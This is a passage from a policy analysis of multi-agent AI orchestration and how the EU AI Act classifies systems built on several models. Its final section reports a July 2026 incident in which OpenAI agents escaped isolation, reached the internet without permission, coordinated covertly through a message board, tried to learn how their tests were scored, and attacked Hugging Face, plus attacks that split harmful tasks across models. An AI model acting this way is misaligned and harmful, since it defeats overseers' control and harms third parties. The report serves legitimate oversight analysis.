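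Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one paper supplied 180 of the configurations, so the average does not describe multi-agent systems in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment mostly used one small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. In that experiment, debate scored 56.7 per cent on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1 per cent and used fewer tokens.

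*PACE* also gives a reason to doubt that any universal threshold exists. Suppose that in each round of discussion an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability b. If a share p of the agents starts out right, the next round changes that share by (1 − p)a − pb, so discussion lowers it whenever p is above a/(a + b). This threshold is 75 per cent if a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, and 50 per cent if the two probabilities are equal. It depends on how the agents respond to one another and on whether anything checks their changes of mind. A test that rejects bad changes lowers b, which moves the threshold towards 100 per cent.

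Communication can also help when agents hold different information, which is likely in a network whose members belong to different firms. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents each held some of the clues. One agent with all the clues solved it 92.5 per cent of the time. The five agents solved it by debate 18.2 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All five mentioned every private clue they held in only 6 per cent of cases. Stronger models may well share information better, but it clearly isn't enough for a network to contain the right information.

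Dividing a job among layers of agents loses information, because each report to the layer above leaves something out. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from records of research agents that a single finding survives one summary about 57 per cent of the time, and that agents misunderstand about one instruction in sixteen. Its formula predicts that an agent working alone on 100 findings would include about 12 in its answer, and a team with one extra layer about 6. A team can still be worthwhile because the lead agent sees less material and so picks up fewer errors, and for very large jobs the team costs less for the same yield.

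### Can weaker models together match a frontier model?

Few studies test this claim directly. A good test would compare mid-sized models from several developers with a frontier model on long tasks, giving both sides the same tools and budget. None of the studies discussed in this section does all of that.

The closest early result is Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 system in which several models draft answers and others refine them in layers. According to *AdaptOrch* (2026), it scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5 per cent for the best individual model. The system used open-weight models and the individual model was GPT-4o, so a group of weaker models beat a frontier model of the day. But AlpacaEval measures which of two chat answers an AI judge prefers, which is very different from measuring whether a system can carry out a cyberattack or plan an experiment.

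Other favourable results compare teams with baselines below frontier performance. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent on a test of general assistant tasks, but scored only 23 per cent. *ORCH* (2026) combined models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and beat the best of the three by 17 to 19 points on a hard multiple-choice test. On school-level mathematics problems, the team scored 94 per cent and its best member only 44 per cent. The single models were probably badly set up, since 44 per cent is very low for models of that generation.

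Several recent orchestrators are small models that direct much stronger ones. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models trained to send work to frontier models. Its developer reports that the family matches and often surpasses the best single model. Results like this show that a good orchestrator can add capability at the frontier, but they don't show what it adds to a team without a frontier model.

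The most informative test across developers is Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers. Chen starts from the fact that a router or a vote can only return an answer that one of its models gave, so it fails on every question that all of them get wrong. If the best of five models answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and all five miss the same 15 per cent, no router or vote can exceed 85 per cent.

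Models fail together more often than their pairwise similarity would suggest. On one set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330, more than twice the number that a standard statistical model predicted. The estimate is rough because 17 is a small number. Still, the pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and removing the strongest models from a pool cannot reduce the number of questions that every model misses.

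Choosing the right model for each question was also hard in practice. On an easier mixture of tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 per cent, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7 per cent. The four routers that Chen tried achieved almost none of that gain, and one of them sent every question to the best model. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a similar maximum gain on business questions, where the best of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 88.4 per cent and a perfect choice among them would have scored 92.8 per cent.

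Chen's limit applies only to systems that select among answers. An orchestrator that splits a problem into parts can produce a result that none of its models would have reached alone. The only evidence on mixed teams doing that kind of work comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested 13 combinations of stronger and weaker models, within and across developers, on a web-browsing test. Mixed teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

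It is also unclear which role in a team needs the strong model. *OptAgent* (2026) tried 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialist models for running buildings, and found that a strong orchestrator did well with small specialists, while strong specialists could not make up for a weak orchestrator. But Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator on web browsing. In both cases the strongest model seems to account for much of the team's performance, and the five-model example has no such model.

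Weaker models have the best chance of matching stronger ones on work that splits into independent parts and has a result a machine can check. Searching a large body of software for known kinds of flaws fits that description better than designing a new weapon does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that smaller models can outperform larger ones on hard reasoning problems if they use their run-time compute well, though not reliably. So the lack of evidence that weaker models can match stronger ones in general is only limited reassurance about particular dangerous tasks, which nobody seems to have tested directly.

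### What a regulator can infer from an evaluation

A capability test gives stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a test network is clearly able to do so, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the budget, tools and number of attempts it was given. To judge whether a negative result will hold after deployment, a regulator needs to know all of those conditions and whether users will face the same limits.

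The budget matters most. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of run-time compute and comparing generations of models over the same wide range. Readers most need to know whether the curve was still rising when the test stopped, because if it was, the score is a lower bound. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops reaching harder tasks. Reports should also state the budget's price and date, because the cost per token is falling and a run that only a government can afford this year may be cheap next year.

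The report should also say how many attempts the agent had, what counted as a success, and whether the agent was told when it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points for agents that were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points for agents that were not. A test without such feedback will understate what a model can do for users who can check its answers. Tests can also understate capability if they leave out tools, memory, or later improvements in scaffolding. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which a developer applies safeguards at a capability level somewhat below the one it considers dangerous, to leave room for enhancements that appear after the test.

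Even if each of the five models in a product like the sixth company's passes its own tests, those tests can't reveal harmful behaviour that arises only when the models interact, and they don't measure what the orchestrator adds. If the product only routes questions or takes votes, a regulator could use Chen's limit as a simple screen by running all five models on the same questions and counting how many all five get wrong. If it splits up tasks or runs code, someone has to test the whole system at the largest budget a customer can buy. That result would hold only for one set of models and one version of the orchestrator, and the sixth company can replace either in an afternoon.

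## How does the EU AI Act classify a system built on several models?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for GPAI models and AI systems. In the five-model example, the five developers fall under the model rules and the sixth company falls under the system rules. The sixth company's duties depend almost entirely on what it sells the orchestrator for. If it sells the orchestrator to employers for sorting job applications, it will face the Act's heaviest duties for systems from December 2027. If it sells the same software as a general assistant, it may have few duties beyond transparency, although the Commission and some legal scholars disagree about that.

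Lawmakers first wrote the Act around AI systems, then added the rules for GPAI models when products such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025). The resulting chain of responsibility runs from the model's provider to the system's provider to the deployer. Lawmakers wrote these rules before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act "faces significant obstacles" in governing them.

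### Does combining models create a new model?

If the law counted the orchestrated group as one GPAI model, the sixth company would be its provider and might have to assess systemic risks. The Act defines AI systems and GPAI models but never defines "AI model" on its own. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, borrow a definition from computer science, where a model is a mathematical function learned from data. In textbook notation it is y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ stands for the parameters adjusted in training. An agent also has an interface and tools and runs in a particular environment, so Hacker and Holweg classify it as a system.

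A system in which an orchestrator chains five models together is better counted as five models than as one, because nobody adjusted the five sets of parameters together and the Commission traces each model back to its own pre-training run. The notation alone does not quite settle the matter, since five functions chained together also form a function, with parameters θ₁ to θ₅, and a regulator could call the whole chain a model. A mixture-of-experts model also contains a kind of router, which sends each piece of text to a few of its internal sub-networks, but it is one model because its developer trains the router and the sub-networks together.

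The Act's wording supports the same reading. A company can place either a model or a system on the market, but Hacker and Holweg point out that only a system can be "put into service" or have a deployer.

The European Commission says that the existing definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left out any mention of agents because they wanted to regulate systems whatever their architecture. On their reading, an agent built on another firm's model creates two regulated objects, a model and a system, which may have different providers, so the five-model example has six regulated objects, five models and one system.

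Scaffolding uses no training compute, so the one-third rule does not make the sixth company a model provider. Hacker and Holweg reach the same conclusion for orchestration, document search and tool-calling, which do not change a model's weights. They add that under the opposite rule, a firm that attached document search to a chatbot would be responsible for the whole underlying model, which lawmakers did not intend.

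They think a modification that significantly changes a model's risks can still make the modifier a provider, even if it falls short of the one-third rule for training compute. Scaffolding would qualify only if it altered the model itself, which they call "a big if". They also concede that the new risk may arise only in the system, which the rules for models do not cover, and that the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

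The answer changes if the sixth company trains a model. If it used the five models' answers to train a single replacement, the replacement would be a new model with its own training run, and the company would be its provider. A small router trained only to pick which model should answer would also be a new model, but its task is probably too narrow for it to count as general-purpose.

### What does the "general-purpose AI system" label add?

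Article 3(66) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. The definition doesn't limit a system to one model, so the sixth company's orchestrator qualifies if it can serve a variety of purposes.

Hacker and Holweg stress that classification depends on what the system can do, not how anyone uses it. If an employer bought a general assistant and let staff use it only for scheduling, it would remain a general-purpose system because it would still have its wider abilities. A product that its maker had locked down so that it could only process job applications would be harder to classify.

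The label itself brings almost no duties. The duties for general-purpose AI in Chapter V of the Act apply to models and their providers, so the sixth company cannot acquire them by having a general-purpose system. As an AI system provider, it has the same basic duties as any other:

- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans uses such as harmful manipulation and social scoring. Hacker and Holweg read some of these bans as covering any system capable of the banned behaviour, even if its provider never intended it. On that reading, a provider cannot use the general nature of its product as a defence.
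- **Transparency.** Under Article 50, a provider must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that they are doing so. It must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect.

The company that assembles an orchestrator bears the transparency duty. When it combines text from five developers' models into one answer, the rewriting may remove a marker that one developer put into its model's text, so the company has to mark the final output. A chatbot that talks to a customer must disclose that it is an AI. Hacker and Holweg think that an agent emailing a restaurant need not do so, because the recipient reads its output without interacting with the system.

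These duties already apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act generally began to apply. Certain providers with content-generating systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty.

### Who is the provider when an integrator combines other firms' models?

The sixth company develops the orchestrator and sells it under its own name, which makes the company the provider of the system. The five developers remain providers of their models. If the sixth company moved outside the EU, the Act would still apply to it as long as people used the system's output inside the EU, according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

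Its customers can become providers too. Under Article 25, this happens in three situations:

- a firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- a firm substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- a firm changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The change-of-purpose rule matters most for orchestrators, because a customer can redirect a general assistant with a paragraph of instructions. An employer that bought one and used it to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to show that the system complies with the Act, even though it did not train any of the five models or write the orchestrator.

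The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, sets out the help such an employer can expect. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original system provider must supply enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A careful sixth company will therefore include that statement, leaving the employer with no right to its help under this provision.

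The Omnibus also requires a high-risk system's provider and anyone supplying a model, tool or service for the system to sign a written agreement. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply GPAI models. So if its product were high-risk, the sixth company would need agreements with all five developers, even for an open-weight model that it had downloaded.

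Hacker and Holweg, writing before the Omnibus passed, complained mainly that a new high-risk provider could not get what it needed from the companies that trained the models. They wanted the duty to cooperate with new providers extended to model providers. The Omnibus did not do this, and the duty still binds only whoever first marketed the AI system. The written agreements partly solve this problem, but how much they help depends on bargaining, and a start-up with five large suppliers is in a weak position to demand testing access from each.

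### When is the combined system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk by two routes. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product-safety laws and needs an outside safety assessment. Medical devices and machinery are the usual examples. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

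- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

The European Commission's *AI Act* page names CV-sorting software as an example.

Both routes start from the intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its architecture. They say a provider should first list all of these, along with the data flows and connected systems.

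#### Linked modules

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would classify several AI systems as a single system if they form a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission says this is to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules through system design. The same would apply to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

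Suppose the sixth company uses one model to extract work histories from CVs, another to score them, and a third to write a shortlist. On its own, the extraction model might not count as high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But here the extracted histories feed the scores, so the exemption does not apply and all three models belong to one high-risk system. A module can stay outside that system if it is separable and does not influence the decision. A program that only reminds candidates of their interview times would probably qualify.

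Adding a person to approve the shortlist does not change the classification either. In the Commission's view, human involvement helps only as evidence that the AI's task is procedural or preparatory. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which a tool that scores applicants is likely to do.

This rule combines the purposes of a system's parts. It does not cover dangerous capabilities that models have only in combination, unless the provider also intends an Annex III use.

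Classifying a system by its intended purpose also requires a provider who intends one. When agents from several operators find one another on the open internet, the combination may have no provider, and so no intended purpose to assess. An employer that deliberately connects two such agents to screen applicants would be easier to bring under the Act, because it has given them a high-risk purpose and may have become a provider by doing so.

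The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final text appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version will not bind courts. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will matter more to integrators.

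#### The dispute over general assistants

A general assistant can sort CVs, assess a loan application or mark an exam even if nobody sells it for those jobs. Under the Commission's draft, it would be high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed a recruiter using the product.

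Hacker and Holweg argue that a general-purpose system is high-risk only if its provider specifically aims it at a high-risk use. They cite Article 25, whose change-of-purpose rule applies to general-purpose systems that are not yet high-risk. The rule would be redundant if all general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start.

That argument is weaker than it first appears, because the change-of-purpose rule would still apply in some cases under the draft. If a provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses of its general assistant, the assistant is not high-risk, and the rule would apply to a customer who ignored the exclusion. A better objection is that the draft partly undermines its own distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, because it uses what users might foreseeably do to decide what the provider intended. The Commission may change the passage, and the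 Court of Justice may reject it.

If the Commission's reading survives, most providers will probably write thorough exclusions, because otherwise they would have to meet the high-risk requirements for every use that a general assistant might have.

Product-safety law raises a further problem when a doctor uses a general assistant for diagnosis. Under EU law, whether a product is a medical device normally depends only on what its manufacturer intended it for. The assistant would then not be a medical device, and its use might not be high-risk under the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25 should prevail, so that whoever redirects the assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and they want lawmakers to write this into the Act. This problem doesn't arise for recruitment because Annex III lists it directly.

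#### The duties and their dates

A high-risk provider must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, and meet quality standards for data;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and make sure the system keeps logs;
- design for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity;
- run a quality-management system, assess whether the product conforms to the Act, and register it in an EU database.

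For recruitment tools, the Act lets the provider do the conformity assessment itself. A deployer must monitor the system while using it.

The Omnibus postponed these rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, the one on quality management.

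Several of the duties fit an orchestrator badly. Hacker and Holweg doubt that a company can govern training data it has never seen. The amended data provision may relieve the sixth company of this duty, because the requirements apply only to testing data when a system is developed without training models. It is unclear whether this covers a company that trains nothing itself but relies on five trained models.

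Hacker and Holweg also expect full logs of every agent's steps to take a lot of storage, and think people may be unable to monitor agents working quickly and in parallel. They propose minimum intervals for human review.

The sixth company might also swap one model for a cheaper one every few weeks. A substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment, so the company would have to plan for such changes in its original risk assessment or repeat the conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

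The company could also lose an exemption if it makes frequent changes. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly.

### Which authority supervises the orchestrator?

National market surveillance authorities normally supervise AI systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under the Omnibus, however, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a GPAI model when the same company or corporate group developed both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology law, dates this power to 2 August 2026.

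Which authority supervises a system can therefore depend on who owns the models and the application. A policy brief by Nugteren for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as an example of a product with several layers. Anthropic supplies both the model and the application around it, so the AI Office would supervise the system as well as the model. In the five-model example, the same layers have separate owners, so the AI Office supervises the five developers and a national authority supervises the sixth company.

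Under this split, the AI Office may hold documentation on all five models without having authority over the orchestrator, while the national authority can investigate the orchestrator but did not receive the developers' reports. If one of the five developers built the orchestrator and used its own model alongside the other four, it would be hard to say which regulator had authority over the product.

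### Could the Commission designate the combination?

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It could designate one of the five models because of what that model can do inside an orchestrator. In its answers about agents, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

Reaching the orchestrator itself is much harder. Each possible argument runs into trouble:

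1. The Commission could claim that the five models and the software around them are one "model", since the Act leaves that word undefined. This would conflict with its own practice of tracing models to separate training runs, and with Recital 97, which describes a model as a component of a system.
2. It could claim that the sixth company has modified one of the models so much that it has become a model provider. But the company hasn't changed any weights, and even Hacker and Holweg, who favour a broad test for modifications, doubt that scaffolding alone meets it.
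3. It could use its power to update the compute threshold and the designation criteria, and write combinations into them. The EU treaties allow secondary legislation of this kind to change only non-essential parts of a law, and what the law regulates is hard to describe as non-essential.

So the Commission can almost certainly designate only individual models. It could designate all five if each met the criteria on its own. Each developer would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from its model's use in agents. The sixth company would still have no such duty, although it alone knows how the models work together.

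### Are the system rules enough?

Hacker and Holweg call for a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer because interactions between agents create new risks. Their legal conclusions are more cautious. They consider a new category of "GPAI agents" for general-purpose agents that other firms build on. They give orchestrators as one example, because an orchestrator can spread an error to every agent it directs.

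They find good reasons for the category. Dealing with a risk once, at the source, is cheaper than leaving it to every firm downstream. The duties on model providers may miss the effects of scaffolding, which determines which tools a model can use and how much it may do unsupervised. The models inside an agent may also be below the thresholds. Some risky uses appear on neither high-risk list, such as a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world.

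They counter that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has to foresee and reduce it. Additional duties would also burden the many small firms that build agents. Liability law and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, also cover some of the risks. They see "no major urgency" for reform, and call the idea of a separate base agent more theoretical than empirical for now.

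Their main argument against the category does not work for the five-model example. Only developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. None of the five developers has such a model, so nobody in the chain has to foresee what the orchestrator might do. The argument is much stronger for an orchestrator that directs a frontier model.

The case for waiting has to rest on evidence about capability instead. Studies so far give little reason to think several weaker models can generally match a frontier model, so the gap in the law may have few practical consequences today. Hacker and Holweg say multi-model orchestration is one of the developments that would strengthen the case for a new category, and suggest using the Act's scheduled reviews to reconsider.

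### The five-model example, classified twice

The table assumes that the same five models and the same orchestrator go into both products. Only the sixth company's stated purpose differs.

| Question | General assistant | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a new GPAI model? | No | No |
| Is it a general-purpose AI system? | Yes | Only if it can still serve other purposes |
| Who provides the system? | The sixth company | The sixth company |
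| Is it high-risk? | Under the Commission's draft, yes, unless the company consistently excludes high-risk uses. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, no | Yes, under Annex III, point 4(a) |
| What does the sixth company owe now? | Respect for the prohibitions, transparency, support for staff AI literacy | The same |
| What is added on 2 December 2027? | Nothing, if it is not high-risk | All the high-risk duties, plus agreements with the five developers |
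| Who supervises the system? | A national authority | A national authority |

Because the product is a general assistant, its legal position depends largely on how its provider describes it. If the sixth company excludes hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in its contracts, instructions and advertising, the product stays out of the high-risk class even under the Commission's draft. The exclusions would not address abilities that no list mentions, such as finding flaws in other people's software. If the five models together turned out to be good at this, the high-risk rules would not require the company to test for it, and none of the five developers would have to evaluate the combination.

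The product gets much closer scrutiny because it is a recruitment tool, even if it only compares CVs with a job description. The sixth company can't avoid this by giving each model a small part of the work or by having a recruiter approve the results. It must document and test the whole system, keep logs and obtain what it needs from its five suppliers. The employer must monitor the system while using it.

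None of those high-risk duties applies for another year. Until then, the legal limits on how the tool treats applicants come mainly from the EU's data protection law. Article 22 of that law restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement.

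## Do the duties on frontier models already cover agent networks?

The EU's rules for AI systems impose few duties on the sixth company unless it sells its orchestrator for a high-risk use. That would matter less if the duties on model developers covered agent networks. The European Commission's public position is that Europe has the rules it needs. The Commission has a good case on paper for a network that runs on one frontier model. It has almost no case for the five-model example, because the duties that deal with networks apply only to developers of models with systemic risk, and none of the five developers has such a model.

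An incident in July 2026 was a hard test of whether these duties work in practice. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into another company's systems, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk but gives little detail. Most of it is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

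The code already covers agents that work together. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, picks out three provisions:

- Developers must evaluate a model's tendency towards collusion (agents coordinating in ways that harm consumers, competitors or the public) and miscoordination (agents with compatible goals failing to cooperate).
- The capabilities they must consider include tool use, interaction with other AI systems and access to critical infrastructure.
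- The safety measures include "techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents".

In its answers about agents, the European Commission points to some of the same material, citing Measure 5.1, point 7, and entries in Appendices 1.3.1, 1.3.3 and 3.2 as the places where the code deals with a model's autonomy and its use in agents. So a developer that has signed the code can't leave agents out when it assesses its model.

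The Commission told Soares that these duties also apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. So if customers begin connecting a model to other firms' agents a year after its release, the developer has to take that into account.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions AI agents as one use of general-purpose AI models, and names loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that developers must address. The listed risks don't depend on how many agents are involved, so a cyberattack by a thousand cooperating copies of a model is cyber offence just as an attack by one copy is.

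In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was answering a question about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development. The remark was not a considered judgement about networks that span several companies, and the Commission still describes its thinking on those networks as preliminary.

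### The argument from concentration

The best argument for relying on these duties is that an orchestrator needs models to direct, and in the tests so far the strongest model on a team seems to have accounted for much of the team's performance. If the most capable agents run on models from a dozen or so developers, then duties on those developers cover most of the networks worth worrying about, no matter who wrote the orchestrator.

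Those developers also have information that regulators lack. When customers use a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives every request and can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

Developers can sometimes detect a distributed operation even when the people behind it try to hide what they are doing. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. State-linked attackers had split the operation into tasks that looked innocuous individually, and Claude carried them out without the full context. The article uses the case to criticise the EU's reporting rules. But Anthropic, the model's developer, reported the campaign, as we would expect if developers can see all the pieces when they pass through one service.

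Attackers can also divide the pieces among several services. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model. Together they produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, against under 3 per cent for either model alone. Nugteren presents this as a failure that emerged only from interaction, which is slightly misleading because the experiment was about adversaries who deliberately combine safe models. For the argument from concentration, though, deliberate misuse is the more worrying case. Anthropic could have seen only the requests sent to Claude, and the rest could have gone unseen because anyone can run Llama on their own computers.

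How much escapes in this way depends on how concentrated agent use is. The most useful figure would be the share of agent activity that runs on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but neither the Commission's answers about agents nor Nugteren's brief gives it. Epoch AI counted about a dozen developers above the threshold in mid-2025, a number that may grow, but the count doesn't show how much agents use those developers' models.

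Even good usage data would probably make the market look more concentrated than it is. Companies that sell access to models can count requests, but nobody can easily count the use of downloaded models. The data would therefore miss the use that developers can't monitor.

An average across all agents would also mislead, because most agents do dull work and regulators care about the few that could do serious harm. Those few probably run on frontier models today, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those behind the July break-in. OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and it gave no date. If the prediction is right, the argument from concentration will eventually stop holding.

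The developer of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the full set of duties, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The developer has to assess how the model behaves in agents, but can't monitor the accounts of people who run their own copies. If the model is below the threshold and the Commission hasn't designated it as having systemic risk, the developer doesn't have to assess agent behavior or monitor accounts.

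### What one developer can't test or see

Nugteren accepts that the Act and the code are a good foundation. But she argues that each duty assumes a company can assess the risks within its own control, and that this assumption fails when agents from different companies interact.

Testing is the clearest example, because a test for collusion examines the tendencies of one model and can miss behaviour that appears only when that model interacts with others. No developer can test its model with every possible partner. But Nugteren also points out that shared standards such as Agent2Agent make these interactions easy to foresee, so a developer can't plausibly call the risk unforeseeable.

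This objection is weaker when all the agents are copies of the same model, because the developer can run a thousand copies in a test environment and watch what they do. The code's references to collusion and miscoordination give the developer a reason to do this, although Nugteren would like the Commission to explicitly require interaction testing.

Monitoring after release has a similar limit. Article 72(2) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others. It doesn't create a way for them to share their findings, so each company sees only its own side of an exchange and nobody sees a pattern that spans several companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that when agents from different organisations interact, some failures are beyond the reach of any one organisation's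 controls.

Companies then report what little they know about incidents to different authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid model in which the Commission and the member states share enforcement. Developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring agent accepts false figures from another company's agent, partly because its underlying model tends to treat other agents' output as true. The model's developer might report this tendency to the AI Office. The scoring system's provider would report the wrong scores to a national authority. The company whose agent sent the figures might report nothing, since it may have no duty to report on its system. An investigator would have to identify all three parties and combine their logs.

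Even with complete logs, it is hard to tell which agent caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the exact step 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked 15 to 30 per cent of cases as uncertain. A company that holds only its own part of the logs is unlikely to do better.

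The Commission's draft guidelines on reporting incidents with high-risk systems don't help much. Fernández Ashman and colleagues complain that the draft assumes a single system causes each incident and gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report one. They expected the guidelines to take effect in August 2026, but the high-risk rules now start in December 2027, so the Commission has time to fix these problems.

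Some harms that the AI Act misses fall under other laws. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination. Nugteren thinks competition law may suit cases like this better than the AI Act. However, competition authorities will have the same trouble finding out which agents did what.

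### The July 2026 incident

The strongest evidence about how the duties work in practice comes from cybersecurity tests that OpenAI started on 8 July 2026. The tests used tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 11 July many were attacking Hugging Face.

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI's software would score their tests.

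The agents' joint achievements matter for the patchwork AGI hypothesis as well as for the law. According to METR, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. One agent also took on organising the others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. OpenAI likewise describes the group's capabilities as well beyond what any individual agent might have achieved.

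This is good evidence that cooperation can add capability at the frontier, but it doesn't show that weak models can do the same. The main participant was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and agents running on Sol also took part. They worked with reduced safeguards and very large reasoning budgets. Neither investigation measured what a single agent could have done with the whole group's budget, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

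The incident also tests the idea that developers can watch what their models do. OpenAI ran the servers, owned the models and kept the transcripts, but did not detect the attack for days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents use RubyGems, a public software registry, to reach the internet. Late in the month, an OpenAI team notices agents posting messages and going online without permission |
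| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity disrupts an internal server. The repairs happen to erase the first message board |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests build another board |
| 11 July | About 700 agents are attacking Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a breach |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
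| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |

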